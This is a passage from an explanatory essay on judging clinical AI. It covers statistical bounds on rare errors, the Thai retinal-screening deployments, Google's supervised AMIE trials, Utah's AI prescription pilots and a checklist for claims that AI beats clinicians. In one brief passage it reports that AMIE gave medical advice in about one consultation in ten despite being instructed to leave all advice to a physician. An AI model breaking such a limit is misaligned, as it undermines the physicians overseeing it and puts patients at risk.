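| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if none of o1's wrong answers about the 76 Boston emergency patients had been dangerous, its true rate of dangerous errors could have been nearly 4%. In a department with 50,000 patients a year, that would mean almost 2,000 dangerous errors annually. With 1,500 cases and no dangerous errors, the upper bound would fall to 100 a year.

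The *n* in this formula should include only cases the AI answered. If the AI sees 1,500 patients with chest pain and defers 500, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If only 50 of the 1,000 answered patients had a heart attack, the AI could find all 50 and still have a true miss rate as high as about 6% for heart attacks. The bound is also looser for smaller patient groups. If 100 of the 1,000 don't speak English and the AI makes no serious misses among them, its true rate of serious misses in that group could still be as high as 3%.

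A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. These figures also assume that future patients will resemble those in the study, and that someone followed those patients long enough to notice a miss.

### Eye screening in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), an early field study, shows how an AI's abstentions can cause problems in a clinic. The team observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand where Google was testing an AI that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Nurses had previously assessed the photographs themselves and then sent them to an eye specialist. Beede and colleagues report that most nurses felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present, although their ability varied.

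The AI rejected many of the photographs as too poor to grade. Refusing to guess from a bad photograph is sensible, but those patients then had to travel elsewhere to see a specialist. A hospital that tested the AI only on old, clear photographs wouldn't have foreseen this problem. Running it for a few weeks with the clinics' own cameras, without using its results in patients' care, probably would have revealed it.

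A larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The AI gave its recommendation during the visit, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The AI was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. Of the 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) received a referral.

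That 31.5% combines patients with signs of disease, patients with poor eyesight and patients whose photographs the AI couldn't read, so it doesn't show how often the AI abstained. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists several supposed advantages of AI among the study's unanswered questions. One is that patients may be more likely to follow a referral they get on the spot, which matters because a correct referral only helps patients who see the specialist.

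### AMIE under supervision

Google has also moved AMIE, the diagnostic language model described earlier, from published cases toward real patients. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version that interviews a patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan, but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician who reviews the draft later. In 60 simulated consultations, raters preferred AMIE's diagnoses and plans to those of two groups working under the same rule, one of primary care physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

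AMIE was instructed to defer to a physician on every patient, so it has no coverage to report. It can save a physician time on the interview but not on the decision. AMIE followed the rule against giving advice in 90.0% of consultations, and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did so in 91.7%, so even a blanket instruction to abstain failed about one time in ten. AMIE scored 64.2% on asking about red-flag symptoms, the warning signs of something dangerous, while the two clinician groups scored 40.0% and 51.7%. AMIE's lead is large, but its score still leaves many warning signs unexplored. The clinicians were also working in an unfamiliar way, because doctors don't normally withhold advice when they interview patients.

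*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients exchanged text messages with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and it suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it. The patients then saw their own clinician, who received AMIE's summary.

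The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. Of the 114 patients who began a conversation with AMIE, 100 completed it. Seven conversations ended because of technical problems or departures from the study's rules, and five because of system failures. The remaining two patients had booked appointments for something else but turned out to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, which the study excluded. A system for routine use would have to detect such patients and hand them over to a clinician.

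The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but by the 3/*n* rule, up to 3% of conversations could still need stopping. The supervisors also intervened in other ways. One asked a patient further questions to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE about the date of an operation.

Eight weeks later, a panel established the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed the right diagnosis among its first seven for 90% of them and put it first for 56%. Physicians who didn't know which answers came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', but they found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value. The clinicians had the advantage of an examination, the patient's records and AMIE's summary.

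AMIE's 90% score is less reliable than it looks because no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Those diagnoses often rested on the judgement of the clinician who saw the patient, and many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list beforehand. The score may therefore partly reflect AMIE's influence on them.

Two other facts about the study matter more for deferral. AMIE's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, and rose during the conversation in either case. A confidence threshold would therefore have been a poor way to choose which patients to hand over to a clinician, at least with the Gemini 2.5 models the study used, which Google has since replaced. Clinic staff had also screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues acknowledge this and call for larger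 trials with close human supervision.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further than supervised conversations by becoming the first US state to let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. The company, Doctronic, agreed to strict limits in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI can only renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the AI can renew 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

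The AI first checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine label and a pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The case goes to a physician if the answers conflict or fall outside the guidelines, or if the patient or pharmacist asks for one. According to a January 2026 article in Medical Economics, patients the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit.

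Most of these are real deferrals, because a physician is available to take the case. The one exception in the agreement is when the AI can't identify the patient or read the prescription. It then tells the patient it can't help and gives them an email address for technical support, which isn't enough for someone about to run out of blood pressure tablets.

In October 2026, Utah added three pilots, covering acne prescriptions, more refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, is closer to diagnosis because the AI issues a patient's first prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, similar to those for renewals.

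| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can prescribe | Renewals of 192 drugs | A short list of treatments applied to the skin |
| A physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
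| Upper bound if the first stage has no serious errors | 1.2% | 3% |
| Upper bound if the first two stages have none | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Medical Economics instead describes Doctronic's first stage as 250 decisions in each class of drug. That would be much safer than 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, which averages barely more than one patient per drug.

The last two rows are my reason for thinking that the limits on scope matter more than the early reviews.

 

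With bounds this loose, an error-free start is weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen. The 192 drugs include blood thinners such as apixaban, where a missed interaction or a new bleeding problem could be serious. Other mistakes carry less risk. A wrong skin cream is unlikely to do lasting harm, and a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician once thought right.

The later checks are also limited. Suppose Doctronic's AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000, or ten a month. A 5% sample would include an average of 0.5 of these errors, so in most months the reviewers would find none.

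The reporting rules are better because Doctronic must tell the state every month how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The state can use these figures to measure the AI's coverage and to detect whether it is overcautious or careless. But the review plan sets no pass mark for any of these measures, and Doctronic only has to report patient harm that it becomes aware of.

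Utah's medical board objected that the AI would authorize renewals without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in April 2026 that the pilot was still in its first stage and a physician was approving every renewal (*Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). Constantin reports that by July the board wanted the pilot halted. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, says the incidents reported so far carried at most minor-to-moderate risk. That is encouraging, but it comes from a period when physicians could catch mistakes.

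Doctronic's proposal also shows how a comparison can test a different task from the one the AI would perform. As evidence of its AI's ability, the company cites its own study of 500 online urgent care visits, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. This agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since both can be wrong, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a tablet is still safe for a patient to take.

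### Whether to wait for evidence on outcomes

Supporters of earlier use argue that normal care is not safe or available enough to be the default. Raters judged 4.6% of the physicians' decisions in the K Health study potentially harmful. Dose of AI's *The proof problem* cites a World Health Organization forecast of a global shortage of more than 10 million health workers by 2030. Doctronic says in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that patients who can't renew a prescription may stop taking their medicine.

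Where care is scarce, an AI that defers too many cases also harms patients. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 people in a remote district for an eye disease that 100 of them have. Everyone it identifies as having the disease gets treated, but some of the people it defers never travel to a specialist.

| Of the 100 people with the disease | Cautious setting | Less cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| The AI identifies | 58 | 82 |
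| The AI wrongly clears | 2 | 8 |
| The AI defers | 40 | 10 |
| Treated if half of those deferred see a specialist | 78 | 87 |
| Treated if nine in ten do | 94 | 91 |

The cautious setting produces a quarter as many serious misses, but it leaves more people untreated unless at least 80% of deferred patients reach a specialist. The example leaves out false alarms, which would count against whichever setting caused more of them.

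Critics reply that nobody should assume a benefit that has not been measured. Anna Goldenberg and Jenna Wiens, who both build clinical AI, argued this in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026.

*Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?* (2026) summarizes requests for prospective and ideally randomized studies, and for designs that can show whether the AI caused a change in patients' health. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (2026) notes that the lack of patient outcome data often leaves the devices' benefit unproven, but doesn't prove them ineffective. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the real test for AI that advises patients is real-world triage, where he thinks clinicians still have the advantage.

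The two sides disagree less than it seems, because researchers would use supervised trials of the AI in practice to collect the evidence that critics want. Requiring proof of better outcomes before any use would make that proof impossible to get. It is harder to decide when to remove the supervisor. The case for removing the supervisor early is strongest where the task is narrow, mistakes are easy to reverse and patients would otherwise get no care. But where there are no doctors, a patient whose case the AI defers may have nowhere to go. A shortage of clinicians therefore justifies using such an AI only if someone has arranged for these patients to be seen, by video if necessary.

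### A checklist for claims that AI beats clinicians

1. Would these clinicians do the job without the AI, and did they have their usual references, tests and colleagues?
2. Did the cases include patients with missing information and patients who never received a diagnosis?
3. Does the mix of early, advanced, common and rare disease match the clinic where the AI will work?
4. Could both sides decline a case, and did declining score better than a wrong answer?
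5. What share of cases did each side answer, and who was more accurate at the same share?
6. Did the researchers leave unanswered cases out of the score, and does the result survive putting them back?
7. Who saw the patients the AI handed over, how long did they wait, and how many were diagnosed correctly?
8. How many serious misses were there among the answered cases? If there were none, what is three divided by the number of those cases?
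9. Do the answers hold for each group of patients the clinic treats?
10. Has anyone shown that patients were healthier with the AI than without it?
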